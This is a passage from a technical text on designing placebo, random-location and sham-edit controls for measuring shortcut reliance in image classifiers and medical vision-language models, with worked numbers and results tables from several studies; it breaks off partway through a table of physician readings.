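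Using a coloured square as the placebo when testing that network for reliance on rulers will give a wrong answer. Suppose that pasting a ruler raises the melanoma score by 0.20, of which 0.10 is shortcut reliance and 0.10 is general sensitivity to edits. The coloured square also raises the score by 0.10 because it is an edit, but it lowers the score by 0.15 because the network treats it as a sign of a benign spot, so its gap is −0.05. The placebo-adjusted gap is then 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25, two and a half times the true reliance. A dark brown strip could cause the opposite error. If it looked like pigment and raised the score by an extra 0.10, the adjusted gap would be zero and the test would miss the ruler shortcut.

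*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) shows how much the effect of the same patch varies between models. The experiment blended coloured patches step by step into ten photographs of melanomas and recorded how much each network's output changed per step. Some networks had been trained on photographs in which half of the benign moles had such patches, and others on photographs without any. For a ResNet-18, the average change was 0.0053 per step with the biased training data and 0.0006 with the patch-free data, a ratio of about 9. The ratio was about 13 for a vision transformer, about 28 for an EfficientNet, and in the hundreds for a ConvNeXt, which hardly responded when trained without patches. A coloured patch would be a reasonable placebo for the networks that never saw one in training but a very bad one for the others.

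The study also tested the networks with only their ImageNet pretraining, without further training on skin photographs. The output of this vision transformer changed by 0.0013 per step, about 60% as much as that of the transformer trained on the biased photographs (0.0021). A model can therefore respond strongly to a patch without having had the chance to learn to treat it as a sign of a benign mole.

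Training can also make an object nearly neutral. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects into photographs of ten kinds of scene and trained networks to name the scene. In one series, they pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest. They then trained further networks on versions in which the dog also appeared in every picture of one more scene, then two more, and so on up to all ten. Finally, they removed the dog from the bamboo forest test pictures:

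- When only bamboo forests had dogs, accuracy on those pictures fell from 97% to 78%.
- When six of the ten scenes had dogs, it fell from 95% to 81%.
- When seven or more scenes had dogs, it changed by two points at most.

A developer who controls the training data can use this result to make a placebo by pasting the same grey square into training pictures of every class, but an auditor testing a finished commercial model cannot. An object that appears equally in all classes still hides part of the picture. Another of Yang and Kim's scene networks, whose training pictures all contained an object, correctly classified 94.0% of test pictures with the objects and 95.5% without them. Removing the object raised the network's confidence on 86.7% of the pictures it classified correctly.

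The car experiment has the same problem. Rosenzweig and colleagues chose their random squares from the middle of the BagNet's range of scores, so the squares were selected to be close to neutral for that network. In the BagNet's pictures, they flipped 10.65 positions on average, 16% of the 67.42 that the shortcut squares flipped and fewer than either of the other two placebos. The black box was trained on the same photographs for the same task but played no part in choosing the squares. For that network, the random squares reproduced 58% of the shortcut squares' effect, more than either of the other placebos.

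A researcher with access to the training data can check whether anything resembling the placebo occurs more often in one class. Without that access, using several dissimilar placebos offers some protection, since a grey block, a speckled block and an unrelated object are unlikely to carry the same cue. If the gaps measured with these placebos are similar, the choice of content matters less, but if they differ widely, it is more honest to report a range.

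### Patches optimised to change nothing

It may seem better to let the model itself define what is neutral. Yang and Kim did this in a separate experiment, in which they computed a patch that looks like a dog but leaves the network's output almost unchanged. They call the pictures with and without it "functionally similar". The method starts from the pixels of a real dog, placed in a picture x, and adjusts them to make the following quantity as small as possible:

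‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ − 0.01 × ‖δ‖ + R

Here δ is the change to the picture, f gives the network's scores for all classes, and the bars measure the overall size of a list of numbers. The first term keeps the output the same. The second rewards a large change to the picture, since otherwise the best solution would be to change nothing. R keeps the pixel values valid and discourages changes outside the patch. In the published example, the patch still looked like a dog and changed the output by 0.2, compared with an output size of 31.9.

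Yang and Kim tested tools that highlight the parts of a picture that are important to a model's prediction. A good tool should not highlight a dog that makes no difference to the prediction, but most of the tools highlighted one in more than 80% of the pictures. The dog patch works well for this test because its effect on the prediction is known.

Using this patch as a placebo requires the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Commercial services rarely provide them. The patch is also specific to one network and one picture, so a researcher would have to compute a new one for each combination.

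A more basic objection is that the optimised patch is neutral in the wrong way. A placebo should cause whatever change the act of editing causes, so that the researcher can subtract it, but the optimisation removes that change. The strip model reacts to any hard-edged strip, yet its gap for the optimised patch would be near zero. This could happen even if the patch had strong edges, because its other pixels could cancel their effect. Subtracting this gap from the ruler's gap of 0.30 would leave about 0.30, and the model would look exactly like one that relies on rulers.

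### Matching the operation

A better placebo applies the same operation as the real test, in a version that should not matter. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared this choice with a weaker one in a method that looks for shortcuts automatically. The method proposes an edit, such as replacing the background, and treats the background as a shortcut if the edit changes the model's output significantly more than a set of harmless "null" edits does.

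When the method used generic pixel edits as the null, it accepted every real candidate in its first round. It also accepted 10 of 30 placebos that applied the same operation as the real candidates but harmlessly, for example by replacing a background with another of the same type. In 9 of 28 further tests, it flagged an edit even though Alavi had already retrained the model to ignore what the edit changed. The method uses images on which the model's scores are extreme, and Alavi explains that any large edit moves such scores. Minor pixel changes are therefore a poor control for replacing an entire background.

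When Alavi used same-operation placebos as the null, both kinds of false alarm fell to zero, and the method still accepted all the candidates from the first round. Alavi chose this null after seeing the false alarms, so the zeros are weaker evidence than a fresh test would provide. The original error rate does not depend on that choice. It shows that comparing against mild edits can mislabel about a third of harmless large edits as shortcuts.

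Replacing one lake with another keeps the area, the kind of border, the natural look and most of the content, while a patch of flat colour keeps only some of these. Such a swap is possible because every image has some background. A ruler is either there or not, so the closest equivalent is an object of similar size and shape that appears equally often with both diagnoses. When a generative image model makes the edit, the matched placebo uses the same model but leaves the artifact in place.

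Alavi's test measures how far the scores move instead of counting changed predictions. In an experiment with eight artificial shortcuts that all pointed to the same label, changing one of them rarely flipped a prediction, because the other seven still pointed to that label. A test based on flips found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the test based on scores found all eight. The counts for the car detector may therefore miss part of each patch's effect, and that part may differ between a shortcut square and its placebo.

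### Purple dots without a placebo

Recent work on vision-language models does not always include such controls. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFlamingo, which completes text about an image. Their results suggested that blue or purple marks make the model more likely to call a skin spot malignant. Dermatologists often mark a spot with ink before a biopsy, so such marks could be a shortcut.

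To test this, they generated pictures of healthy skin with an image model, added four dark purple dots at random, and measured the probability that the next word after "this lesion is" would be "malignant". When the prompt contained no example cases, the dots affected this probability on both light and dark skin. When the prompt included examples with diagnoses, they affected it only on dark skin. Both results matched their method's predictions.

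The experiment compared the dotted pictures only with the same pictures without dots, not with pictures that had dots of another colour or marks of another shape. The result therefore shows that the dots change the output, but not that the model treats them as ink. The pictures contained no lesion, so the dark dots were the only things in them that could be mistaken for one. Pfau and colleagues had a similar suspicion about ink.

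Identical dots lost their effect on light skin once the prompt contained examples, although a dark dot stands out more on light skin than on dark. This is some evidence against general sensitivity to edits, but that sensitivity could depend on the prompt. Green dots of the same size and brightness would show whether the colour matters, and brown dots would show how the model responds to something that looks like a mole.

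In the same paper, Janizek and colleagues pasted pictures of skin onto a face or scalp and compared them with skin on a neutral background. The model was less likely to call a spot malignant when the background was a face or scalp. Pasting the same pictures onto another patch of plain skin would have shown how much of the difference came from the pasting.

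## The same edit in another place

A neutral patch changes an edit's content but keeps its location. In a *random-location control*, the researcher instead makes the same kind of edit, with the same shape, size and tool, in a part of the image where it should not affect the answer. If the model's prediction changes just as much there, the original prediction gap is poor evidence that the model relies on the artifact.

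### Moving a mask and moving a paste

Making the same edit in another place is easiest with masks. To test whether a skin classifier relies on rulers, a researcher might black out the ruler in one copy of a photograph and an equally large strip of bare skin in another. If the melanoma score falls by 0.30 when the ruler is masked and by 0.10 when the skin is masked, the ruler accounts for about 0.20 of the 0.30 drop. Because both copies contain the same black strip, the researcher doesn't have to decide what a neutral patch should look like.

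When the edit pastes in an artifact, the control should be a neutral patch pasted in another place. A model that recognises rulers anywhere will respond to a ruler pasted in an unusual place, and subtracting that response would remove the reliance the researcher wants to measure. Moving the artifact itself tests whether its position matters. Networks can be sensitive to position, which is why Rosenzweig and colleagues tried each patch at many positions.

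Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, used random masks on medical vision-language models. They measured a margin, the log probability of the correct answer minus the log probability of the strongest wrong answer:

specific effect = (margin on original − margin with evidence masked) − (margin on original − margin with random region masked)

The margin on the original image cancels, so the specific effect is the difference between the margins on the two masked images. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question has probability 0.60 with the evidence masked and 0.88 with a random region masked. The margins are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, so the specific effect is about 1.59.

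Lan and colleagues trained a small model to lose support for an answer when the evidence is masked, as a larger model does. This could have taught the small model to lose support whenever any part of an image is masked. On retinal images that contained the finding, the specific effect rose from 0.786 with ordinary training to 2.023 with theirs. If the model had only learned to respond to masking, it would have lost as much support under the random masks, and the specific effect would not have risen.

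Sometimes the control mask seems to do almost nothing. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) tested the vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B on 524 questions about pictures. The model answered 37.0% correctly with the relevant detail masked and 59.2% with a control mask of equal area elsewhere. The control mask lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with the unedited pictures, and the confidence interval for the change (−4.4 to 2.3) includes zero.

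The 1.1-point drop in accuracy could hide a larger effect, because accuracy reflects only the net change. It would have fallen by the same amount if the control masks had turned 50 correct answers wrong and 44 wrong answers right. Many of the masks were also tiny. In a third of the questions the detail covered less than 0.21% of the picture, and a model that ignores a mask that small could still react to a large rectangle.

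Edits of equal area can still change an image by different amounts, especially with inpainting, in which software fills a region with plausible content. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) used pictures with and without their text to find directions in a model's internal activity that carry text. For the control, the same inpainting software filled random boxes without text, matched to the text boxes in number, area and proportions. The directions found with the text edits produced a 69.6-point drop in text reading, compared with 0.1 for those found with the random boxes. The control was probably a milder edit, because text is full of sharp edges, while a box of blank wall filled with more wall hardly changes. That is unlikely to account for such a large difference, but researchers can measure how much each edit changes the pixels and choose control regions with a similar amount of change.

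### A chest X-ray audit with two control places

The choice of control region can change the result a great deal. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and one image-only classifier on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Most questions asked whether a finding, such as pneumonia, was present, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray.

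In 452 of the cases, a radiologist had marked the region that shows the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out this region and counted how often a correct answer changed. They then blacked out a rectangle of the same size in one of two other places:

- The *corner mask* covered the image corner farthest from the marked region.
- The *matched mask* covered the mirror image of the marked region on the other side of the chest. This was possible in 322 cases. In 119 others, the mirrored rectangle would have overlapped the marked region, so they shifted it along the same side. The remaining 11 regions were too large for either, and the mask went to the corner.

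Their measures are percentages of the answers that were correct on the original X-ray. The *causal grounding rate* is the share that changed when the mask covered the marked region. The *irrelevant-mask stability* is the share that stayed the same when the mask covered another place. The specific effect, which they call the *grounding specificity premium*, is the causal grounding rate minus the share that changed under the irrelevant mask. This is the same calculation as a placebo-adjusted gap, but the target is genuine evidence instead of an artifact.

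For MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical vision-language model, masking the marked region changed 33.5% of the correct answers. The corner mask changed 5.6%, so the specific effect was 33.5 − 5.6 = 27.9 points. The matched mask changed 15.3%, which reduced the specific effect to 33.5 − 15.3 = 18.2 points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each mask changed for the four systems that use the image.

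| System | Marked region | Corner | Matched place | Specific effect (corner) | Specific effect (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

Some specific effects differ slightly from a plain subtraction because they include only the cases that the system answered under every mask involved.

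The specific effect stayed above zero for all four systems with either control, so hiding the marked region mattered. But the corner was a weak control, because a corner of a chest X-ray usually shows little anatomy and is often already dark. A black rectangle there probably changes the image less than one over a lung. With the corner mask, general edit sensitivity seems to explain about a sixth of MedGemma's changed answers (5.6 of 33.5 points). With the matched mask, it seems to explain almost half. For Qwen3-VL, the estimated share rises from 56% to 77%. A control mask that changes the image too little understates general edit sensitivity, so the researcher wrongly attributes the difference to the evidence or the artifact.

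The choice of mask also affected the classifications. Lotfinia and colleagues tried a rule that counts a system as using the image only if at least 90% of its correct answers stay correct under an irrelevant mask. With the corner mask, the rule agreed with their main classification for every system. With the matched mask, it could no longer classify Qwen3-VL or MedGemma-1.5-4B.

### Is the matched place too strict?

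The matched mask can have the opposite problem. Some lung diseases affect both sides of the chest, so masking the mirrored region may hide evidence too. Pulmonary edema, or fluid in the lungs, is a likely example. On edema cases, the three vision-language models in the table kept 73% to 88% of their correct answers under the corner mask but only 42% to 67% under the matched one.

The breakdown by position fits this explanation. Based on the published percentages, the matched mask changed about 57 of MedGemma's 373 correct answers, and about 48 of those were changed by mirrored masks. Mirrored masks changed 18.9% of the answers in the cases where they were used. Shifted masks changed 5.5%, about the same rate as the corner mask overall. The comparison is only suggestive because shifted masks were used on different cases, often ones with a marked region near the middle of the chest.

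A radiologist also read 100 of the same X-rays under each mask and kept 90.7% of the correct answers under the matched mask, compared with 89.2% to 90.4% for the three vision-language models on the same X-rays. The readers knew that some images contained black rectangles, so the rectangle itself probably didn't mislead this radiologist. The radiologist's answers more likely changed because the mask hid evidence or because of ordinary inconsistency between readings. The models' answers hardly vary when they see the same input twice, so inconsistency explains little of their changes, but hidden evidence could explain some.

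If the corner understates general edit sensitivity and the mirrored place overstates it, MedGemma's true specific effect lies between 18.2 and 27.9 points. Reporting both estimates is better than choosing one. Another option is to mask an area close to the target, such as a ring of tissue around a lesion.

The marked regions are also imperfect. Of 120 regions, one radiologist rated only 58 as covering the main location of the finding, and another rated only 47. When a mask leaves part of the evidence visible, the causal grounding rate will be too low, regardless of the control.

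### Swapping the whole X-ray

A black rectangle is unusual wherever it is, so in another test Lotfinia and colleagues instead replaced the entire X-ray with one from a different patient and kept the question the same. The new X-ray had the same label for the finding in one version and the opposite label in the other. The same-label swap is the control, because the correct answer stays the same. A system that always read the X-ray correctly would change 0% of its answers under the same-label swap and 100% under the opposite-label swap.

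| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question it answered, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when the label stayed the same, and the confidence interval for the difference (−1.0 to 3.9) includes zero. Its answers were sensitive to the image but did not follow the finding, so the 15.0% alone would not show that it reads the X-ray. On 1,380 questions from CheXpert, which comes from another hospital, the difference was 0.8 points.

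The masking results for Mistral were similar, but they come from only 25 correct "yes" answers on the marked cases. Masking the marked region changed 40% of those answers, and the corner mask changed 44%.

The swap has its own weakness, because the replacement X-rays match only on the label for one finding. The patient's other diseases, any medical devices and the direction of the X-ray beam can all differ, so a system that relied on one of these as a shortcut would also seem to follow the label. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the 680 questions in which both replacements had the same beam direction as the original, the difference for the four systems that use the image fell to between 16.1 and 33.5 points. The drop may only reflect a different mix of questions, but some of it could come from systems using beam direction as a shortcut, since X-rays taken from front to back often come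 from portable machines used on sicker patients.

### Noise and a photograph of a cat

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Neither contains evidence of disease, so this test shows how each system's answers shift when the input is far out of distribution.

The image-only classifier shifted toward "yes", reporting the finding in 76.6% of the questions with noise and 84.0% of those with the cat. Gemma, Qwen3-VL, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Mistral shifted to "no" and never answered "yes" to either picture. Gemma often declined to answer, usually because there was no chest in the photograph. LLaVA-Med kept answering "yes", as it did for real X-rays.

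The direction of the drift matters for the mask test because the finding was present in all 452 marked cases, so the correct answer was always "yes". A drift towards "no" under a black rectangle would raise the causal grounding rate, while a drift towards "yes" would lower it and could be one reason the image-only classifier changed so few answers under any mask. A black rectangle is much less strange than a cat, so it may cause a weaker drift or one in a different direction. Masking X-rays without the finding would have shown whether the systems drift towards "yes", but Lotfinia and colleagues masked only the marked cases.

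For the same reason, the drop in accuracy without the image is a poor measure of how much a model uses the image. A model that answers "no" for every cat is right about all the healthy cats and wrong about all the sick ones, so its accuracy depends on how many of the cats are sick.

### When the place is part of the shortcut

A random-location control assumes that the researcher knows which places do not matter to the model. But a model that relies on shortcuts may use places that a doctor would ignore. Laterality markers, for example, often sit near the corners of an X-ray, so a corner mask would be a bad control if it covered a marker that the model uses.

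In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested tools that explain predictions, so they needed X-rays on which a model's answer clearly depended on the marked region. They kept a question only if the answer flipped when an image editor removed the finding from that region and stayed the same when they edited everything outside it. This filter suited their purpose, but a search for shortcuts would need the cases they discarded. If editing the background flips the answer, the model may be sensitive to edits in general, or it may rely on a marker in the background.

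The problem is more serious when the artifact's position predicts the label. In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) painted a dot on CIFAR-10 training pictures. The dot's colour matched the class in one version, and its position did in another. A network trained without dots classified 75.1% of clean test pictures correctly. The networks trained with dots scored 28.5% when colour indicated the class and 41.9% when position did.

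They then trained a second network to edit the pictures so that the classifier could not use the dots. For the colour dots, it only had to change the colour. For the position dots, changing the colour did not help, so it had to paint background over them. A recoloured dot is a neutral patch in the artifact's place. For the position shortcut, this placebo keeps everything the model relies on, so the placebo-adjusted gap would be close to zero. Moving the dot does not produce a neutral picture either, because the new position may indicate another class.

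Place and content can also work together. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 training picture and tested the network on clean pictures:

| What the pixel had in common within a class | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|
| No pixel changed | 94.0% |
| Colour only | 85.3% |
| Position only | 46.2% |
| Position and colour | 15.6% |

Position alone reduced accuracy far more than colour alone (48 points against 9), the reverse of what Müller and colleagues found with their larger dots. Together, position and colour reduced it by 78 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. The network seems to have learned the combination, although accuracy losses need not be additive.

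An artifact's effect on a network can depend on its position even when the position does not predict the label. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) imitated X-ray markers with a short line that was red for one class and blue for the other, always in the upper left corner. The training images never show the line anywhere else, so the network might not respond to it in other positions. A researcher who pasted the line at random positions could therefore miss the shortcut.

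### Crossing content with place

The remedy is to vary content and place separately. The researcher makes four edited copies of each image, with the artifact or a neutral patch in the usual or an unusual place. Suppose a classifier gives an unedited X-ray a COVID-19 score of 0.10, and that markers normally sit in the upper left corner. The scores for the four copies might be:

| | Upper left corner (usual) | Lower right corner (unusual) |
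|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Neutral patch | 0.20 | 0.15 |

It is easiest to start with the neutral patch in the unusual corner and work towards the marker in its usual place:

- The patch in the unusual corner raises the score by 0.05. This is general edit sensitivity, plus the effect of whatever the patch hides.
- The same patch in the usual corner adds another 0.05. The model may treat any object there as a sign of disease, or it may simply be more sensitive to edits in that corner.
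- In the unusual corner, the marker scores 0.10 more than the patch. The model responds to the marker itself, even out of place.
- In the usual corner, the marker scores 0.30 more than the patch. This is 0.20 more than in the unusual corner, so most of the response depends on the marker being where the model expects it.

These parts add up to the whole gap of 0.40 (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20). A researcher with only one control would get a different answer depending on which it was. Subtracting the score for the neutral patch gives 0.30 if the patch is in the usual corner and 0.35 if it is in the unusual corner. The difference of 0.05 could be either a place shortcut or a sensitive corner. Subtracting the score for the moved marker gives 0.25, which is too low because the moved marker still triggers part of the shortcut.

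Trying the neutral patch in several more places can help settle that. If the score rises only in the corner where markers usually sit, a shortcut based on location becomes more likely. If it rises in every corner, the model is probably just sensitive to edits near the border.

Other models would produce different patterns. If all four scores are about 0.40, the model responds to any pasted object, like the strip model in the ruler example. If the marker scores higher than the patch by the same amount in both corners, the model recognises the marker anywhere. If the marker and the patch score the same but both score higher in the usual corner, the model may have learned the place alone, as with the position dots. A researcher who tested that last model only in the usual corner would find no difference between marker and patch, and could wrongly conclude that it doesn't rely on a shortcut.

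The size of the combined effect depends on the scale. In probabilities, the marker's advantage over the patch is three times as large in its usual corner as in the other corner (0.30 against 0.10). In log odds, it is only about twice as large (1.39 against 0.64). A researcher should choose the scale before seeing the scores.

Another corner or a strip along the border is a better unusual place for the marker than the lungs, where it would hide signs of disease. The images should also start without a marker. Otherwise the researcher has to erase the original one, which is another edit and has to be the same in all four copies.

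A crossed design would also have made the marker test by DeGrave and colleagues more informative, because their random swaps varied content and place together. Pasting the markers where markers never appear would have shown whether the networks recognised the letters anywhere in the image or only in their usual position.

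## Sham edits when an image editor makes the change

A black rectangle or a pasted strip changes only a known set of pixels. Many researchers now use software that fills the region with plausible content instead, because an X-ray with a smoothly erased tumour looks more like a real X-ray than one with a black rectangle over it. But nobody can tell exactly what the software changed by looking at the image.

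Inpainting tools work on a marked region, but generative editors follow an instruction such as "remove the backpack" and often redraw the whole picture, so pixels far from the backpack can change too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used a generative editor to remove objects from photographs. The researchers discarded an edited photograph if more than 20% of its pixels had changed or if less than half of the changed pixels lay on the object, so a photograph could pass with up to half of its changed pixels outside the object.

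Image editors also leave traces that a model can detect. Gurram inpainted patches of healthy tissue in medical images and trained a small network to distinguish the edited images from untouched ones. The network reached an AUC of 0.83, while two physicians who tried to pick out edited images reached 0.54 and 0.55, close to guessing. An edit that a doctor cannot see may still change a model's prediction. A *sham edit* measures the size of that change by running the same tool while leaving the artifact or finding in place.

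### Three kinds of sham edit

Suppose a skin classifier gives a mole a melanoma score of 0.40 when a real ruler lies beside it, and 0.15 after an image editor has erased the ruler. The prediction gap is 0.25. A researcher could check how much of it comes from the editor in three ways:

- **Change nothing.** The editor receives the same photograph with an instruction to leave everything as it is. Any change in the score comes from redrawing the picture. This control misses the effect of filling a region with new content.
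- **Keep the artifact.** The editor regenerates the strip where the ruler lies but draws a ruler there again. This puts new content in the right place. It fails if the new ruler lacks the detail that the model responds to, such as a particular brand's tick marks.
- **Fill the area next door.** The same tool fills an equal area of skin beside the ruler and leaves the ruler alone. This is a control for location with the tool held constant, and it has the usual weakness that the skin it replaces may matter to the model.

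If the scores after these edits were 0.38, 0.34 and 0.35, the editor would account for 0.02 to 0.06 of the 0.25 gap, and most of the gap would come from the ruler.

### Erasing a lesion, and erasing something else

Gurram's experiments are the most thorough use of such controls on vision-language models, covering colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, brain MRI and a mixed set of CT and MRI scans. The models answer questions such as "Is there a polyp?", and the edits test whether the answer depends on the image or only on the wording of the question. The edited feature is genuine evidence for the answer, so a good model should respond when it is removed. A shortcut test with the same design would erase an artifact instead, and a good model should not respond.

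In the main test, 219 images contain a lesion that an expert had outlined. Gurram made two edited copies of each:

- The *erasure* widens the outline by five pixels and fills it using LaMa, an inpainting network.
- The *control edit* moves the same widened outline to a random place on other tissue and fills it with the same tool. No pixel of the lesion changes.

The main test also includes 288 unedited images without a lesion. These expose a model that has learned to answer "no" only when it notices an edit.

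The comparison would still fail if a model could tell erasures from control edits by their texture, for example because LaMa leaves a smoother patch where a lesion used to be. To prevent this, Gurram filtered the images until a classifier that uses only texture could barely tell the two kinds of edit apart (AUC 0.56 in the main test, against a limit of 0.60). Edited images are still detectable after filtering, as the AUC of 0.83 shows, but the trace is a poor clue to which edit was made.

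Gurram's main measure is the *Evidence Sensitivity Gap* (ESG):

ESG = P(model denies or refers | lesion erased) − P(model denies or refers | control area erased)

Here "denies" means that the model answers that the finding is absent, and "refers" means that it passes the case to a human. The ESG is a placebo-adjusted gap computed from the model's answers instead of its scores. A model that always answers "yes", always answers "no" or always refers has an ESG of zero.

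### What nine frontier models did

Gurram tested nine frontier models on 31 October 2026. The table gives the published ESG and the share of erased lesions that each model still reported. The two middle columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Reported the erased lesion | Denied or referred, lesion erased | Denied or referred, control edit | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1% | 58.9% | 11.9% | 0.470 |
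| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 48.4% | 51.6% | 11.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.6% | 48.4% | 10.0% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51.6% | 48.4% | 14.2% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.1% | 47.9% | 13.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 13.2% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.9% | 41.1% | 8.7% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9% | 41.1% | 10.5% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 38.4% | 11.5% | 0.269 |

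The control edits seem to have had little effect on these models. Across the original and control-edited images, all of which contained a lesion, the models answered wrongly in 11% to 17% of cases. No model denied lesions more often than that after a control edit, so the models would probably have missed most of the denied lesions without the edit.

The control still matters for comparing models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older and smaller model, answered "no" to nearly everything. It reported only 5.5% of the erased lesions, which looks far better than any frontier model's result, but it also answered "no" for about 80% of the lesions after a control edit, and its ESG was 0.146.

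Averages over image types can hide a failure of the same kind. On chest X-rays, Claude Opus 5.5 denied or referred about 34% of the erased findings, which on its own suggests some sensitivity to the evidence. But the rate was about 39% after the control edit, so the ESG was −0.05.

Gurram also trained MedScope-4B on erasures and control edits. It still reported 9.6% of the lesions after they were erased, and it reached an ESG of 0.758. LaMa, the tool that made the test images, also made some of the training images, so this result needed a check with tools not used in training.

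### When a model recognises the tool

For that check, Gurram remade 125 of the erasures and control edits with two tools not used in training. TELEA is an older algorithm that spreads the surrounding colours smoothly into the hole, and Stable Diffusion is a generative model. The ESG of MedScope-4B fell from 0.752 with LaMa to 0.664 with TELEA and 0.640 with Stable Diffusion, but stayed above that of the three frontier models in the comparison.

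Gemini 4 Argon still reported 32.8% of the erased lesions when LaMa made the edits, but only 8.8% when TELEA did. Its rate of denial after the control edit also rose, from about 14% with LaMa to 35% with TELEA, and its ESG hardly changed (0.536 and 0.560). Without the control, the model would have seemed much more responsive to the evidence with TELEA. Gurram attributes the difference to the model detecting TELEA's smooth filling and treating it as a sign of editing.

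Training on edited images can produce the same behaviour. Gurram trained four versions of a small model on different kinds of edited image and counted how often each denied or referred an intact lesion after a control edit. The LaMa column is calculated from published figures for the same 125 cases.

| Edited images in training | Control edit by LaMa (seen in training) | Control edit by TELEA (unseen) |
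|---|---|---|
| Erasures only | 24.0% | 43.2% |
| Erasures and inserted lesions | 24.0% | 43.2% |
| Erasures and control edits | 11.2% | 16.0% |
| All three | 16.0% | 23.2% |

Gurram infers that the model trained only on erasures had learned that an inpainted image contains no lesion. Inserting lesions into healthy training images did not help. Including control edits reduced false denials after a TELEA edit from 43.2% to between 16.0% and 23.2%.

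Some of that fall might have occurred only because the models had become more likely to answer "yes". On the main test, the version trained with erasures and control edits reported 15.1% of the erased lesions, compared with 6.8% for the version trained only on erasures. But a general shift towards "yes" lowers denials after both kinds of edit, so it alone would not explain why the ESG rose from 0.544 to 0.768 with TELEA. These figures come from a single training run of each version.

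The editor's effect depends heavily on the tool, even for one model. Gurram measured how far each edit lowered the log odds of the answer "present" in the version trained on all three kinds of image. With LaMa, the erasure lowered them by 14.10 and the control edit by 0.09, less than 1% as much. With TELEA, the erasure lowered them by 10.76 and the control edit by 2.41, or 22% as much. A control edit made with one tool is therefore weak evidence about a test that uses another. Further training with a mix of LaMa and three simpler ways of filling a hole did not clearly help with TELEA. It lowered false denials by 2.1 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.7 to a rise of 0.7.

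### The ring around the lesion

Because the control edit lies elsewhere in the image, a model could learn to say the finding is absent whenever the place the question asks about looks edited. It would then call the finding absent after the lesion is erased and present after a control edit, so its ESG would be high even though it was relying on signs of editing.

To test this, Gurram filled a ring of tissue around the lesion, with the same area as the lesion and starting two pixels outside its edge. In a separate validation set, the model had detected 143 lesions before any edit. When LaMa made the edits, the model missed 7.7% of these lesions after the ring was filled and 4.2% after an edit elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. With TELEA, the rates were 20.3% and 12.6%, a gap large enough to trigger a warning rule that Gurram had set in advance.

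Gurram then looked at the 112 lesions that both this model and its untrained starting version had found. After a TELEA edit, the trained model denied 12.5% with the ring filled and 8.9% with the edit elsewhere. The untrained model denied 6.2% and 4.5%. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the effect of location that training added:

site effect = (12.5% − 8.9%) − (6.2% − 4.5%) ≈ 1.8 points, or +0.018

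The difference is two lesions out of 112. Training seems to have roughly doubled the model's sensitivity to TELEA everywhere, with no special effect at the lesion. The evidence against a special effect is weaker than the small difference suggests, because the confidence interval runs from −0.080 to 0.116 and Gurram chose this comparison after the planned one had suggested a problem. Of the 14 denials with the ring filled, 12 were on chest X-rays, although the comparison included only 17 chest X-rays, so there may be a real site effect there.

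Another of Gurram's controls comes closer to regenerating the region with the finding kept. It starts from the erased image and puts the lesion's original pixels back, so only the five-pixel border of filled tissue remains. The model denied 86.7% of the lesions after a LaMa erasure and 7.0% after this restoration. With TELEA, the rates were 92.3% and 14.0%. When LaMa erased only half of the lesion, the model denied 19.6%. The answers tracked how much of the lesion was visible much more closely than whether the image had been edited.

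### Was the lesion really gone?

A sham edit checks whether the tool changes too much. An erasure can also change too little and leave the finding visible, in which case the model is right to keep reporting it. Gurram asked two trainee physicians, one in internal medicine and one in radiology, to read 128 images without knowing which were edited. They reported a finding on 35 of 64 readings of erased images (54.7%), above Gurram's preset limit of 10%.

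That figure needs its own baseline, because the physicians also reported findings on images that had never contained a lesion:

| Images | Readings with a finding reported |
|---|---|
| Original, lesion present | 55 of 64 (86%) |
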